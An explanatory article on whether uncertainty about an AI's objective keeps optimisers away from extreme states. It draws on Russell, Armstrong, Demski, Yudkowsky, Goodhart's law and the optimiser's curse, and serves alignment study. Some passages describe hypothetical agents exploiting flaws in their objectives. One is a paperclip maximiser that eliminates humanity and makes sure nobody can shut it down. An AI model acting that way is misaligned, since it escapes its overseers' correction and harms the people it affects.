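# Does uncertainty about the objective make AI systems avoid extreme states?

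## Extreme states and uncertain objectives

An AI optimiser scores its options using a rule called its objective, or utility function, and takes the option with the highest score. People write this rule by hand or train it from examples, and either way it can leave out things they care about. One proposed safeguard is to make the system uncertain about its objective by giving it several candidates, each with a probability of being correct. Designers hope the system will then avoid outcomes that score well under only a few of them. AI safety researchers disagree about how much protection this gives.

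### Why optimisers reach extreme states

Much of the discussion starts from a claim by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. He made it in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), a reply to Jaron Lanier's *The Myth Of AI* (2014), which treats the fear of AI as a modern mythology. Russell wrote that a system optimising a function of n variables, when its objective depends on only k of them, will often set the remaining variables to extreme values, and that if people care about one of those variables, they may find the result highly undesirable. He compared this to the story of King Midas, in which "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". In AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell's description of AI risk* (2017), the remark follows two of Russell's premises, that a utility function may not match human values, which are hard to pin down, and that any sufficiently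 capable system will try to acquire resources for its task.

A system may change a variable that its objective leaves out, because variables compete for the same resources. *Against Proxy Optimization*, by the philosopher Sven Neth, illustrates this with a small example. Suppose people care about two goods, happiness x and beauty y, and value the world at x + y. Neither good can fall below zero. The two draw on the same limited resources, with 2ˣ + 2ʸ at most 20, so each further unit of a good uses twice as much as the one before. The world starts with three units of each, for a total value of 6. Beauty is hard to measure, so the designers give the system happiness alone as a proxy, an objective that stands in for the true one. The table lists the most happiness that the system can produce at each level of beauty.

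| Beauty (y) | Most happiness the budget allows (x) | True value (x + y) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.58 | 6.58 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 6.00 |
| 1 | 4.17 | 5.17 |
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |

Happiness rises with each row of the table, so the system chooses the state in the last row. The final step destroys a whole unit of beauty to gain 0.08 units of happiness, and the system takes it because it still increases happiness. True value first rises above its starting total of 6, then falls well below it. The best available state has about 3.32 units of each good. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved a general theorem of this kind about features missing from an objective.

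Russell's "often" is still the right word. If the world in Neth's example starts with two units of each good, the total ends at 4.25, slightly above the original 4, because beauty cannot fall below zero. Neth also gives a case in which the proxy does no harm. If the two goods trade one for one and people value beauty twice as much as happiness, a system that maximises only beauty reaches the state people like best, although happiness ends at its minimum.

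An extreme state is one in which some feature of the world lies far outside the range that the designers or the training data covered when the objective was formed. Such a state need not be bad. Extremity is therefore relative to past experience, and a more capable system will go beyond that experience more often. *If current AIs are mostly weird in extreme cases, what’s the problem?*, from If Anyone Builds It, compares this to food, since nearly everything that a person in a technological civilisation can eat is "extreme" by the standards of what their ancestors had available.

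A quantity can also be extreme by being abnormally constant. Stuart Armstrong, a mathematician who works on AI safety, has made this point about agents with modest targets. Suppose a control system has to keep a factory's daily output v at 100 units, and its utility function is −(v − 100)². Output depends on deliveries, breakdowns and staff, so the system maximises an expected value, which splits into two terms:

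E[−(v − 100)²] = −Var(v) − (E[v] − 100)²

Ordinary management can bring average output to 100, which makes the second term zero. If output still varies with a standard deviation of 5 units, the expected score is −25, and the agent can improve it only by reducing the variance. Stockpiles and spare machines would help, as would control of the suppliers and anyone else who might interrupt production. Output would look normal throughout. The possible gain is finite because the score cannot rise above zero, but an agent with no other objective has no reason to forgo it.

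### The mixture of candidate objectives

Let U₁, U₂, …, Uₙ be the candidate objectives and p₁, p₂, …, pₙ the agent's probabilities that each is the correct one. For every option a, the agent computes

V(a) = p₁U₁(a) + p₂U₂(a) + … + pₙUₙ(a)

and picks the option with the highest V. Where the consequences of a are themselves uncertain, each Uᵢ(a) is an expected utility. The function V is the mixture of the candidates.

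The mixture V is itself a fixed utility function. If no future evidence can bear on which candidate is correct, an agent that is unsure among the candidates makes exactly the same choices as an agent that is certain of V. Uncertainty then changes behaviour only by changing the shape of the function that the agent maximises. An agent that can still learn, however, may do better to ask or wait before it commits.

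The shared budget illustrates how much the change of shape can matter. Suppose the agent has two candidate objectives, happiness alone and beauty alone, and assigns probability p to happiness. It then maximises px + (1 − p)y, which it does by spending the fraction p of its budget on happiness, as long as beauty stays above zero. It keeps three units of beauty when p is 60%, two at 80%, one at 90% and none at 95%, matching the four rows of the table. An agent that is 95% confident in the happiness objective therefore ends up in the same state as one that is certain of it. The weights also depend on the scale of the utilities. Multiplying one candidate's utilities by ten has the same effect on the agent's choices as multiplying its probability by ten relative to the others.

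An uncertain objective can also be represented as a probability distribution over complete rankings of outcomes, or as a partial ranking that leaves some pairs of outcomes unranked. Eckersley's *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2018) describes both, starting from the difficulty of pursuing several objectives that cannot be reduced to one another. A later version, *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems* (2019), presents the link between uncertain objectives and severe unintended consequences as a pair of conjectures.

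### Narrow states

The hope that uncertainty will prevent extreme states conflates how narrow a state is with how unusual it is. A narrow state scores well under few of the candidate objectives. The mixture of these objectives tends to give such a state a low score, because most of the terms in the sum are low. The case for uncertainty directly supports only this conclusion, since the calculation doesn't include how unusual the state is.

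Being extreme and being narrow often occur separately. When health workers eradicated smallpox, they reduced the number of cases to a level unprecedented in recorded history. The resulting state was extreme but not narrow, because almost any plausible objective counts it as good. A city that spends its entire culture budget on opera every year is in a narrow state, which suits only a few of its residents, but that kind of state is too familiar to be extreme.

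The proposal has more trouble with a state that scores well on every candidate objective but is extreme in some respect that none of them includes. For example, suppose the shared budget also covers a third good, friendship, which has a cost of the same form but is missing from both candidates. An agent that divides its probability evenly between happiness and beauty will settle at about 3.25 units of each and reduce friendship to zero. This compromise scores fairly well on both candidates. Armstrong defends the use of mixtures, but he grants in *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* that the problem will always remain if the designers miss some of the key variables.

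The argument therefore extends from narrow states to extreme ones only if candidate objectives that agree about familiar states disagree about unfamiliar ones. We have some reason to expect this when the agent has learned all its candidates from the same data, because they must agree within the range the data cover but can differ beyond it. However, they will not disagree about a feature they all ignore, or where they all extrapolate in the same mistaken way.

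### Uncertainty about the world

An agent can be certain of its objective and still be unsure how the world works. *AGI is likely to be cautious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that this uncertainty alone is a reason for caution. It disputes Russell's claim, saying that an optimiser is likely to push the neglected variables to extremes only if it knows its environment perfectly. The example is a very intelligent agent whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. The agent might have a plan that uses the whole solar system, but there could be physics it has not discovered, or a distant adversary that would notice the plan's power output and destroy the agent. Some steps in the plan would be irreversible. The agent may therefore do better to study the universe first and make paperclips only from resources it can safely spare.

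Even if this is right, it does little to help people. According to the post itself, human survival is probably no more likely as a result, since the agent could store human DNA as a hedge and eliminate humanity anyway, and it would eventually convert everything into paperclips. Readers added that study has drawbacks too. A telescope much better than any existing one might take a good part of the Earth's resources, and before building it the agent would have reason to make sure that nobody could shut it down. One commenter asked whether the value of information might drive variables to extremes, a question the original argument does not address.

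Uncertainty about the world and uncertainty about the objective are mathematically similar, since both lead the agent to average over possibilities. One could even treat "which objective is correct" as another unknown fact about the world. But the paperclip agent only has reason to preserve what might later turn out to be useful for paperclips, whereas an agent that gives real weight to a candidate objective that values human lives loses expected utility when people die, however well it understands physics. The paperclip agent needs better science to resolve its uncertainty, while an agent unsure of its objective needs to find out what people want.

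### Goodhart's law

The fall in true value in the budget example is a case of Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy in 1975, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people try to use it for control. Machine-learning researchers apply the idea to proxies. Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), take the law to predict that optimising an imperfect proxy beyond some critical point worsens performance on the true objective.

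Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, separate four mechanisms, which often occur together. The regressional form comes from noise: if a proxy equals the true goal plus random error, the options with the highest scores will tend to have lucky errors, and their true value will on average be lower than their score. (If goal and error both vary normally around zero and by the same amount, the true value is on average half the score, so selection still helps, but less than it appears to.)

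In the extremal form, selection pushes the system into states where the earlier relation between proxy and goal no longer holds. For example, a formula that relates wind speed to height near the ground becomes inaccurate above the atmospheric boundary layer. The causal form occurs when an intervention breaks the connection between proxy and goal, as when a teacher changes students' grades without teaching them anything more. In the adversarial form, other agents exploit the proxy for their own ends. In the standard example, a story from colonial India that may be a legend, people bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones.

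Russell's claim is closest to the extremal form, which is also where an agent has the least information. The *AISC team report* (2023), by participants in the research programme AI Safety Camp, argues that optimal actions usually lead away from the regions where designers have plenty of data about true value. The agent must then rely heavily on its prior assumptions about how trustworthy the proxy is.

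There are three main positions on whether an uncertain objective is enough to deal with this. Armstrong holds that a mixture of objectives can keep an agent from disastrous trade-offs if it includes all the relevant variables and reflects how much harm the loss of each might do. Abram Demski, in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019), answers that a weighted average of imperfect objectives is another imperfect objective, and he doubts that it would hold up under very strong optimisation. Others would keep the candidate objectives but replace the average with a more cautious decision rule, such as choosing the option whose lowest score across the plausible candidates is highest.

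## The case that uncertainty steers an agent away from extreme states

A state that only a few candidate objectives favour can rank highest in the mixture only if those candidates score it very highly. Russell and Armstrong both build on this, but Russell relies mainly on what a machine can still learn from people, while Armstrong relies mainly on designers carefully writing down what they already know and don't know.

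### The argument in five premises

The argument can be set out as follows.

1. The candidate objectives fit the same evidence, so they roughly agree about ordinary states.
2. They disagree about unusual states, which the evidence does not cover.
3. Any given unusual state scores low under most of them.
4. Their stakes are comparable, so no candidate gives an unusual state a value large enough to swamp all the others.
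5. The true objective resembles the candidates.

If all this holds, an agent that maximises the mixture will usually prefer an ordinary state to an unusual one, and people will usually be better off as a result. The true objective has to resemble the candidates, because otherwise an agent could avoid everything that scores badly under them and still do harm.

For example, suppose an agent manages a reservoir. It has learned a hundred candidate objectives, all equally likely, from ten years of its operators' decisions. Every candidate values a normal year at v. The agent is considering whether to drain the reservoir and generate a record amount of electricity, which has a value of M under candidates with a total probability of q, and −L under the rest. It will drain the reservoir only if

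qM − (1 − q)L > v

Suppose that v is 1 and that draining scores higher than a normal year under only one of the hundred candidates, so that q is 0.01. If draining is worth nothing under the other 99, M must exceed 100. If it is worth −10 under each of them, M must exceed 1,090, because the agent then expects to lose 9.9 points as well as the value of the normal year. The table gives the threshold for M in a few other cases, also with v at 1.

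| Probability of the candidates in favour (q) | No loss under the rest (L = 0) | L = 10 | L = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 12 | 102 |
| 10% | 10 | 100 | 910 |
| 1% | 100 | 1,090 | 10,000 |

Averaging over candidate objectives deters the agent most from a state that few candidates favour and the others treat as a serious loss. It never rules the state out entirely. If one candidate valued a drained reservoir at 2,000 and the other 99 counted it as a loss of 10, the agent would still drain it. The argument therefore requires the stakes to be comparable across candidates.

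Candidate objectives will probably diverge in unusual states, as proxy and goal do in what Manheim and Garrabrant call the extremal form of Goodhart's law. A commenter on Armstrong's post *The reverse Goodhart problem* explains that if two quantities have moved together only under familiar conditions, that alone is no reason to expect them to do so elsewhere. GDP and human flourishing are an example, and optimising hard enough for GDP would probably separate them. An object's mass and its number of protons and neutrons stay correlated over a much wider range of conditions because physics connects them, although an optimiser powerful enough to make a black hole could break even that link. Candidate objectives should therefore diverge where they agreed only because of shared data.

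It is harder to show that most candidates will score an unusual state low, since two candidates also disagree when one of them scores it surprisingly high. Competition for resources gives some reason to expect low scores. In the happiness and beauty budget, raising one good far above its usual level takes resources from the other, so a candidate that values the neglected good will score the result badly. But what is true of any given unusual state may not hold for the state an optimiser selects after searching through many, and Demski's doubts in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* apply to that selected state.

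### Russell's uncertain machines

In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) calls the usual way of building AI, in which people specify a fixed objective and the machine pursues it, the "standard model". He thinks this model is a mistake outside artificial settings such as board games, because people can rarely write down what they want completely and correctly. He argues that our objectives are in us, so a machine that pursues them for us must be uncertain about them.

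Russell sums up his alternative in three principles, which he repeats in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as fully as possible. It starts out uncertain about what they are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour, which for Russell includes commands, requests, inaction and social structures.

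The formal version is called an assistance game. In the simplest case, a human and a robot act together, and the robot must maximise a reward function that only the human knows. The robot starts with a probability distribution over possible reward functions and updates it as it watches and interacts with the human. The human may act differently because the robot is there, for instance by trying to teach it.

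Russell accepts that unresolvable uncertainty averages out, so for him the difference between his model and the standard one lies in the information about preferences that reaches the machine while it is running. A small calculation shows how this gives the machine a reason to ask. Suppose the reservoir agent has a drastic plan that is worth 20 with a probability of 60% and −10 with a probability of 40%, while leaving things alone is worth 1. If it acts at once, its expected value is

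0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 10 = 8

so an agent with nobody to ask would go ahead. If the operators can tell it which case is true, it will carry out the plan in the good case and leave things alone in the bad one:

0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 1 = 12.4

The agent should therefore ask whenever the loss from asking is less than 4.4. An agent that is certain of its objective has no reason to ask, because no answer about preferences could change its choice. Russell uses similar reasoning to claim that an uncertain robot has a non-negative incentive to let people switch it off.

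Russell also expects the machine to be "minimally invasive", in that it will generally avoid changing features of the world whose value it doesn't know. For this, the agent needs some reason to think that change is more likely to do harm than good, as well as uncertainty. If more of a feature is as likely to be good as bad, and by the same amount, the expected value of changing it is zero, so the agent would accept the change for any small gain elsewhere.

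"Preferences Implicit in the State of the World," a paper by Rohin Shah and colleagues that Russell cites here, suggests such a reason. People have already arranged much of their surroundings to suit themselves. If the reservoir's operators have kept a valve closed for years, they probably have a purpose, even if nobody has told the agent what it is. Russell adds that even a machine that knows nothing about human preferences will take "empowering" actions, which increase the number of things people can do.

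These results have limits that matter for extreme states. In an assistance game, people can expect only to be no worse off with the robot than without it, and even this depends on certain assumptions about the robot's prior, including which reward functions it considers possible. The robot must also interpret human behaviour correctly. In Russell's example, a machine that assumes a chess player is perfectly rational might conclude from a losing move that the player wanted to lose.

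### An agent with 1,005 variables

In *Using expected utility for Good(hart)*, Armstrong argues that ordinary expected-utility maximisation can still work well for an agent that may never resolve its uncertainty about values, if designers put everything they know into the utility function. His argument does not depend on the agent asking anyone about those values.

His example has 1,005 variables that people might care about. All of them start at zero and none can fall below it. The agent knows that people care about five of them and about 100 of the other 1,000, but it has no idea which 100. Each possible choice of 100 is a separate candidate objective, so there are more than 10¹³⁹ equally likely candidates. The agent has a budget of 1,000 to invest, and each variable gives diminishing returns. Investing 200 raises a variable to about 14, which is consistent with a square root.

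Armstrong compares three objectives. The simplest is a proxy that averages the five known variables and ignores the rest. A better one is the mean of all 105 variables that people care about. The agent cannot calculate this mean exactly, so it maximises the expected value, giving each unknown variable a 10% chance of mattering. The most cautious objective is the lowest value among the 105, and the agent again maximises its expected value.

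Under the square-root rule, the best investment in each variable under the expected mean is proportional to the square of the probability that the variable matters. An unknown variable therefore receives a hundredth of the investment in a known one and reaches a tenth of the known one's level. The results in the table follow from this rule and are not figures from Armstrong's post.

| What the agent maximises | Each known variable | Each unknown variable | Mean of the 105 that matter | Lowest of the 105 |
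|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the 5 known variables | 14.1 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Expected mean of the 105 | 8.2 | 0.8 | 1.17 | 0.8 |
| Expected minimum of the 105 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The proxy produces the most extreme state, with five variables at 14 and everything else at zero. When the agent maximises the expected mean, it spends two-thirds of its budget on variables that each have only a 10% chance of mattering, and the true mean rises from 0.67 to 1.17. (Diminishing returns are essential to this. If every unit invested always bought the same amount, the agent would spend everything on the known variables, just as it does with the proxy.)

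Armstrong then makes some of the unknown variables "stiff", meaning they need 40 times as much investment to reach the same value. He varies their number from 1 to 99, so that at least one of the 100 unknown variables that matter is not stiff. A stiff variable is as likely to matter as any other unknown variable, but an agent that maximises the expected mean leaves it barely above zero because each unit of investment raises it so little. With square-root returns, its level is about 0.02, compared with 0.8 for the other unknowns. Armstrong considers this a poor result, because the neglected variables very likely include some that people care about.

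An agent that maximises the expected minimum has much more reason to protect the stiff variables, since a single variable at zero ruins the whole score if it turns out to matter. In Armstrong's account, when there are few stiff variables, the agent mainly raises the others, which scores well only if people care about none of the stiff ones. By the time there are 40, the chance that none of them matters is only about 1.4%, and the agent raises all 1,005 variables to the same level.

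With a square root, the shift would come earlier. A single stiff variable has a 10% chance of mattering, and keeping it level with the rest takes less than 4% of the budget, so the agent should protect it from the start. The gradual change that Armstrong describes appears if a given investment in a stiff variable yields a fortieth of the usual value, which is the same as needing 1,600 times the resources. In both versions, protection takes a lot of resources. With 99 stiff variables that each need 40 times the usual resources, every variable ends at about 0.45, including the five that people certainly care about. Those five would have been above 8 under the expected mean.

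The minimum in this example is part of each candidate objective, and the agent still takes an ordinary average over the candidates. Armstrong's example therefore shows, as he intended, that an expected-utility maximiser can be cautious without a special decision rule. But much of the caution comes from the designers' belief that human value is fragile, so that losing one important thing can spoil the rest. Uncertainty then extends this caution to all 1,000 unknown variables, since any of them might be important. Armstrong notes that a softened minimum would allow less conservative trade-offs.

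Armstrong acknowledged that the designers have to supply the list of 1,000 variables, and that the model has no place for a quantity that people might want either high or low. A commenter pointed out that a known variable might stop tracking what people value once the agent optimises it hard. Armstrong answered that an agent with this possibility in its utility function would become more conservative. He conceded that the model does not really deal with other agents who exploit the system, or with values that change over time. Another commenter suspected that real life has too many variables for any agent to do the calculation.

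Armstrong later replaced the minimum with a more detailed scheme in *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart*. In this scheme, some variables are simply good to have more of. Others may be necessary, like the existence of conscious minds, and losing one that really is necessary makes all the simple goods worthless. A third type, such as variables that measure suffering, may become disastrous below zero, with a penalty that grows exponentially as they fall. The agent has a list of each type but doesn't know which entries belong there.

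Suppose that 10 of the 100 possible necessities on the list are real. If the agent gives up one of the 100, it loses a tenth of the expected value of the simple goods, so it will do this only if it can increase those goods by more than a ninth. The exponential penalty is more protective, because it grows tenfold with every 2.3 units that a variable falls. An agent that underestimates the probability of disaster by a factor of ten will therefore let the variable fall only about 2.3 units too far. Armstrong concludes that designers can be fairly imprecise about probabilities, as long as they include every important variable and put it on the right list.

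### Corrections as examples

Designers often discover that they left something out of the objective only when a system damages it. They can then add a penalty for that harm, but the system may switch to the nearest plan that the penalty doesn't cover. AI safety researchers call this the closest unblocked strategy problem. *Defeating Goodhart and the "closest unblocked strategy" problem* (Armstrong, 2019) proposes that the system treat each correction as evidence about a wider class of things to avoid.

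He illustrates this with a robot that crosses a grid to reach a flag and loses one point per turn until it arrives. On its shortest route, it runs over a baby. The designers add a 100-point penalty for this, and the robot then avoids the baby but crushes some vases, which people also valued. The designers could add a penalty for vases too, but the robot would still ignore whatever they had forgotten.

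Armstrong's alternative uses hand-labelled examples and machine learning to estimate how often people value an object of an unfamiliar kind. In his example, they value about one object in six, at a tenth of the value of the baby. Crushing an unknown object then lowers the robot's expected score by 10/6, or about 1.67 points. The best route spares most of the objects, even though the robot doesn't know what any of them is for. It takes nine turns and crosses two unknown objects, for an expected score of −9 − 10 × (2/6), or about −12.3.

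The result depends on the estimate of one in six, and Armstrong expects people to set such estimates too low. In a second version of the example, people actually value one object in three, but the designers start with an estimate of one in twelve. At that estimate, crushing an object loses an expected 0.83 points, less than a single extra turn does. After some damage, the designers raise the estimate to one in nine and then to one in six, where they stop. The robot has noticed that each correction raised the estimate but left it too low, so it moves to one in three by itself. This doubles the expected loss per object to 3.33 points, and the robot takes a route that risks only one object.

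This extrapolation works because the designers' error has a simple form, a single proportion that they repeatedly underestimate. In a comment on the post, Wei Dai asked how the AI would discover the designers' error if they were completely certain that a kind of computation had zero value, when it was in fact very bad. Armstrong replied that this part of the proposal was "more aspirational" and underdeveloped. According to the post, the AI would need a model rich enough to contain all human uncertainty, including kinds that nobody has yet thought of.

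Wei Dai also objected that an AI that never becomes certain what people want could waste enormous resources on values they might have held but do not. Armstrong agreed that the uncertainty would never be fully resolved. He considered the waste acceptable if the AI would otherwise probably cause a disaster by maximising the wrong objective, especially if extra resources add less and less to what people value.

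### Knowing only that proxies fail

In each of Armstrong's examples, the agent has a lot of information, such as a list of variables or an estimated proportion. In *All I know is Goodhart*, he asks how much an agent could achieve if it knew only that maximising its proxy is harmful.

Let T be the true objective, P the proxy and D the difference between them, so that T = P + D. The agent knows P and has a probability distribution over D. Suppose this distribution is symmetric, so that every possible D is as likely as −D. When the agent calculates the expected true value of a policy, the differences cancel and only P remains. The agent therefore maximises the proxy as if it were certain that P was the true objective, however uncertain it is about D.

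Armstrong gives the example of a nail factory, where the true objective T is the number of nails and the proxy P is the number of straight pieces of metal. Suppose the factory's default policy produces 100 pieces, all of them nails, while the policy that maximises P produces 1,000 pieces, of which 10 are nails and the rest are wire. For the second policy, D is 10 − 1,000 = −990. If D were +990 instead, that policy would be worth 1,990, which is 2P − T. If the agent considers both values of D equally likely, it values the policy at 1,000 on average and makes the wire.

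Hardly anyone would consider the second objective plausible, and Armstrong takes this as a sign that we know something about human values that the calculation leaves out. In *The reverse Goodhart problem*, he argues that for every true objective that suffers when an agent maximises the proxy, there is a mirror-image objective that benefits more than expected. A more natural example is someone who cares about average welfare and uses the welfare of the worst-off person as a proxy. The average can never be lower than the minimum, so pushing the minimum up without limit must eventually raise the average too. When we expect Goodhart's law to do harm, we are therefore relying on a specific belief about how proxies relate to what people want.

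The agent can use this belief too. Let d be the default policy and m the policy that maximises the proxy, and write T(d), P(m) and so on for their expected values. The agent learns that maximising the proxy is worse than the default, T(d) > T(m). Substituting P + D for T and rearranging gives

D(d) − D(m) > P(m) − P(d)

The right-hand side cannot be negative, because m is the best policy for the proxy. A difference D and its mirror image −D therefore cannot both satisfy the condition, so the distribution is no longer symmetric and the differences no longer cancel. The average of the remaining differences also satisfies the condition, because the condition is linear in D. An agent that maximises P plus this average will therefore always rank the default above m. In the factory, D has to be more than 900 points lower for the wire than for the default. This excludes +990 and leaves −990, so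 the agent now values the wire at 10.

Armstrong notes that the condition gets stricter as the agent gets more powerful. If a stronger agent could produce a million pieces of metal, the right-hand side would rise from 900 to 999,900. He also acknowledges that the condition is too weak to lead the agent to a good objective without other information.

A commenter argued that the condition may achieve even less, because it concerns only one policy. Unless the agent knows more about the structure of D, it can infer little about any other. Suppose the factory could also produce 990 metal rods, of which only 10 would serve as nails. If the agent's uncertainty about the rods is symmetric and unrelated to its uncertainty about the wire, it still values them at 990. It then makes the rods instead of the wire, and people are hardly better off. The commenter suggested extending the condition to every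 policy that scores too well on the proxy, but thought this might only be a complicated way of building an agent that stops at a good enough score. Armstrong accepted the limitation, writing that "You can't get too much work from a single bit of information".

Another commenter showed that the agent would not know when to stop either, even if it knew much more about the form of the true objective. Suppose people value x + 2y, the proxy is x alone, and x and y together cannot exceed 20. The world starts at x = 2 and y = 10, with a true value of 22. As the agent raises x to 10, the true value rises to 30. After that, x can grow only if y shrinks, and at x = 20 the true value is 20, lower than at the start. An agent that knew only that the end point was worse than the start could not locate the peak at x = 10. If the world had started with its resources fully used, any increase in x would have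 done harm, and if resources were unlimited, the agent should never have stopped.

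## The case that strong optimisation defeats uncertainty

The argument for uncertainty covers most of the unusual states, but an optimiser picks the one with the highest score. When an agent compares many states, one can score highest either because it is good or because the agent has overrated it. Abram Demski and Eliezer Yudkowsky both argue that an agent that searches hard enough will exploit the errors in its objective, even if that objective already accounts for the agent's uncertainty.

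### One more imperfect objective

Demski objects in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* that a mixture of imperfect objectives is itself imperfect. The mixture may be closer to the truth than any single candidate, so it may withstand more optimisation pressure before it fails, but Demski considers this only a difference of degree. He sees no reason why the mixture wouldn't break down about as badly under tremendous pressure.

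Demski also thinks that the mixture gives an agent only a weak incentive to hedge. The agent won't accept a terrible outcome under one candidate objective for a small gain under another, but it will for moderate gains under many others. It also doesn't need to look for outcomes that score well under every candidate. His example is an agent that assigns 50% probability to maximising paperclips and 50% to maximising staples. It could make objects that work as both. But if a combined object takes more than twice as much material as a paperclip or a staple, the agent expects a higher score from making only paperclips or only staples, even though this scores nothing under the other objective.

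Once designers have expressed their uncertainty as probabilities, decision theory tells the agent to maximise expected value, so one could argue that designers can do no better than this. Demski accepts this argument if the probabilities are objectively correct or exactly match the designers' beliefs. He doubts that a real system would meet either condition, because an agent is a small part of a world far more complicated than any distribution it can work with. Its distribution has to be "good enough", and the argument includes no standard for judging that.

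In one kind of case, Demski's conclusion follows from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about missing features. The theorem covers any proxy that rises with each feature it includes, as long as every feature uses up limited resources. A mixture of such proxies is another such proxy, so maximising it eventually minimises every feature that all the candidates leave out, such as friendship in the shared-budget example. Neth adds that people end up worse off than they started under a condition he calls Actual Balance, which requires that some missing feature is currently above its minimum and that every achievable state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present one.

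### How much weight the true objective needs

Suppose the true objective is one of the candidates, an assumption known as realizability. The agent may still sacrifice it. Let the true objective have a probability of 0.4 and two wrong ones 0.3 each. An ordinary state scores 0.5 under all three, while an extreme state scores 0 under the true objective and 1 under each of the wrong ones. The agent calculates:

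Ordinary state: 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.5

Extreme state: 0.4 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.6

The agent chooses the extreme state, even though the true objective is the most probable of the three candidates. Demski says that a candidate's weight sets the rate at which the agent trades it against the others, and doesn't reserve a share of the resources for it. His first estimate is that the true objective needs a weight of more than one half to guarantee that the agent considers it.

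Armstrong replied that this is correct only if the true objective is roughly linear in resources. If people lose a great deal when some key variable disappears, the true objective will score the extreme state much lower. With a score of −1 in place of 0, the total becomes

0.4 × (−1) + 0.3 × 1 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.2

and the agent keeps the ordinary state. In this example, any score below −0.25 is enough. The loss has to be much steeper when the true objective is less probable, however. If it had a probability of 10% and the wrong candidates shared the rest, it would have to score the extreme state below −4, and at 1% below −49. Armstrong's reply therefore works best when designers know that value is fragile and build this into most of the candidates, as he recommends.

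Demski agreed that some further assumption is needed but was reluctant to make one about resources. He suggested starting from how the agent learns its candidate objectives. They all generalise from the same data, which makes it harder to satisfy some while completely failing others. He thought this approach was promising but not quite enough by itself.

Demski writes that without assuming something about what highly optimised options look like, nobody can say how often a search would find a state that is good under the wrong candidates and terrible under the true one. In one simple model, search helps people even though the true objective has a weight of only 0.4. Suppose the agent considers a million options, and their scores under the three candidates are independent and normally distributed with the same variance. The option with the best weighted total will then be, on average, about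 3.3 standard deviations better than a typical option under the true objective.

Stronger search would make the expected result worse only if the true objective's scores had a correlation below −2/3 with those of each wrong candidate. Such a strong negative correlation is unlikely among familiar options, where all the candidates fit the same evidence. It is more plausible at the limits of what resources allow, where the agent can only do better on one candidate by doing worse on another.

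### The optimiser's curse

In the regressional form of Goodhart's law, high scores partly reflect lucky errors. The same happens when an agent picks the option it estimates to be most valuable. It has probably overestimated that option, even if each of its estimates is right on average. Decision analysts call this the optimiser's curse, a term that *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) traces to Smith and Winkler's work in 2006.

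The curse can make an agent choose a worse action, as well as overestimate the value of the action it chooses. In an example from Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, an agent chooses among ten actions. Five are worth 10 each, and the agent's estimates of them have a standard deviation of 2. The other five are worth −20 each, and its estimates of them have a standard deviation of 100. The highest estimate will average about 12 among the five good actions and about 96 among the five bad ones. The agent will choose a bad action roughly nine times out of ten.

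As a remedy, Smith and Winkler proposed treating a high estimate with more suspicion when it is less reliable. If the agent knows how noisy each estimate is, and that the ten actions average −5 with a standard deviation of 15, it can use Bayes' rule to correct its estimates. The estimate of 96 falls to about −3, while the estimate of 12 hardly changes, so the agent chooses a good action. But if it wrongly believes that all ten estimates are equally reliable, the correction leaves their order unchanged and it makes the same bad choice.

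Yudkowsky worries that a wide search will find any such mistake, however rare. Suppose an agent considers a million equally good plans, and its estimates of their value have a standard deviation of 1 point. A flaw in its reasoning adds a further 5 points to its estimates for 100 of them. If the agent compared only 100 plans chosen at random, it would have about a 1% chance of including an affected plan. When it compares all million, the highest estimate is about 7.5 points too high among the affected plans and about 4.9 points too high among the rest. The agent therefore almost always chooses an affected plan, even though only one plan in 10,000 is affected.

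### True values, targets and estimates

Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, coined the term "Goodhart's curse" for the combination of the optimiser's curse and Goodhart's law. He uses three functions to explain why uncertainty about the objective may not prevent it:

- V is what people truly value.
- T is the formal target that the designers tell the AI to pursue, such as a procedure that defines human values in terms of human brains.
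- U is the AI's current estimate of T, or its probability distribution over what T might be.

Designers who rely on uncertainty hope that the AI will be unsure about T exactly where U is far from V, and that this doubt will keep it away from those places. According to Yudkowsky, a wide search will select the places where this fails. In some of them, the AI has underestimated its uncertainty about T. In others, it has estimated T accurately, but T itself is far from V, so better judgement about T won't help.

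For example, suppose a cautious AI takes its estimate of each plan and subtracts twice its uncertainty about T.

| Plan | Estimate (U) | Uncertainty about T | Cautious score | True value (V) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 100 | 5 | 90 | 95 |
| Strange, and the AI is unsure | 200 | 60 | 80 | −50 |
| Strange, and the AI is confident | 150 | 5 | 140 | −50 |

Uncertainty stops the AI from choosing the plan it is unsure about, but not from choosing the strange plan in the last row, which it prefers to the familiar one. Yudkowsky expects such cases to grow more common as the AI becomes less uncertain about T.

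He also considers making the AI so cautious that it never underestimates the gap between its target and what people value. He fears that such an AI would never act, or that programmers would find its caution so inconvenient that they would add exceptions for cases that seemed safe. The AI would then search for flaws in those exceptions.

### Calibration

Demski thinks that calibrated estimates are a better remedy for the regressional form of Goodhart's law than uncertainty alone. Calibrated here means that nobody could improve the estimates by systematically raising or lowering the high ones. An agent that has often seen its highest estimates turn out too high should therefore lower such estimates in future. Demski had claimed that Bayesian reasoning was enough to solve the regressional problem, but he withdrew the claim because that reasoning assumes the agent's initial probabilities are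 correct.

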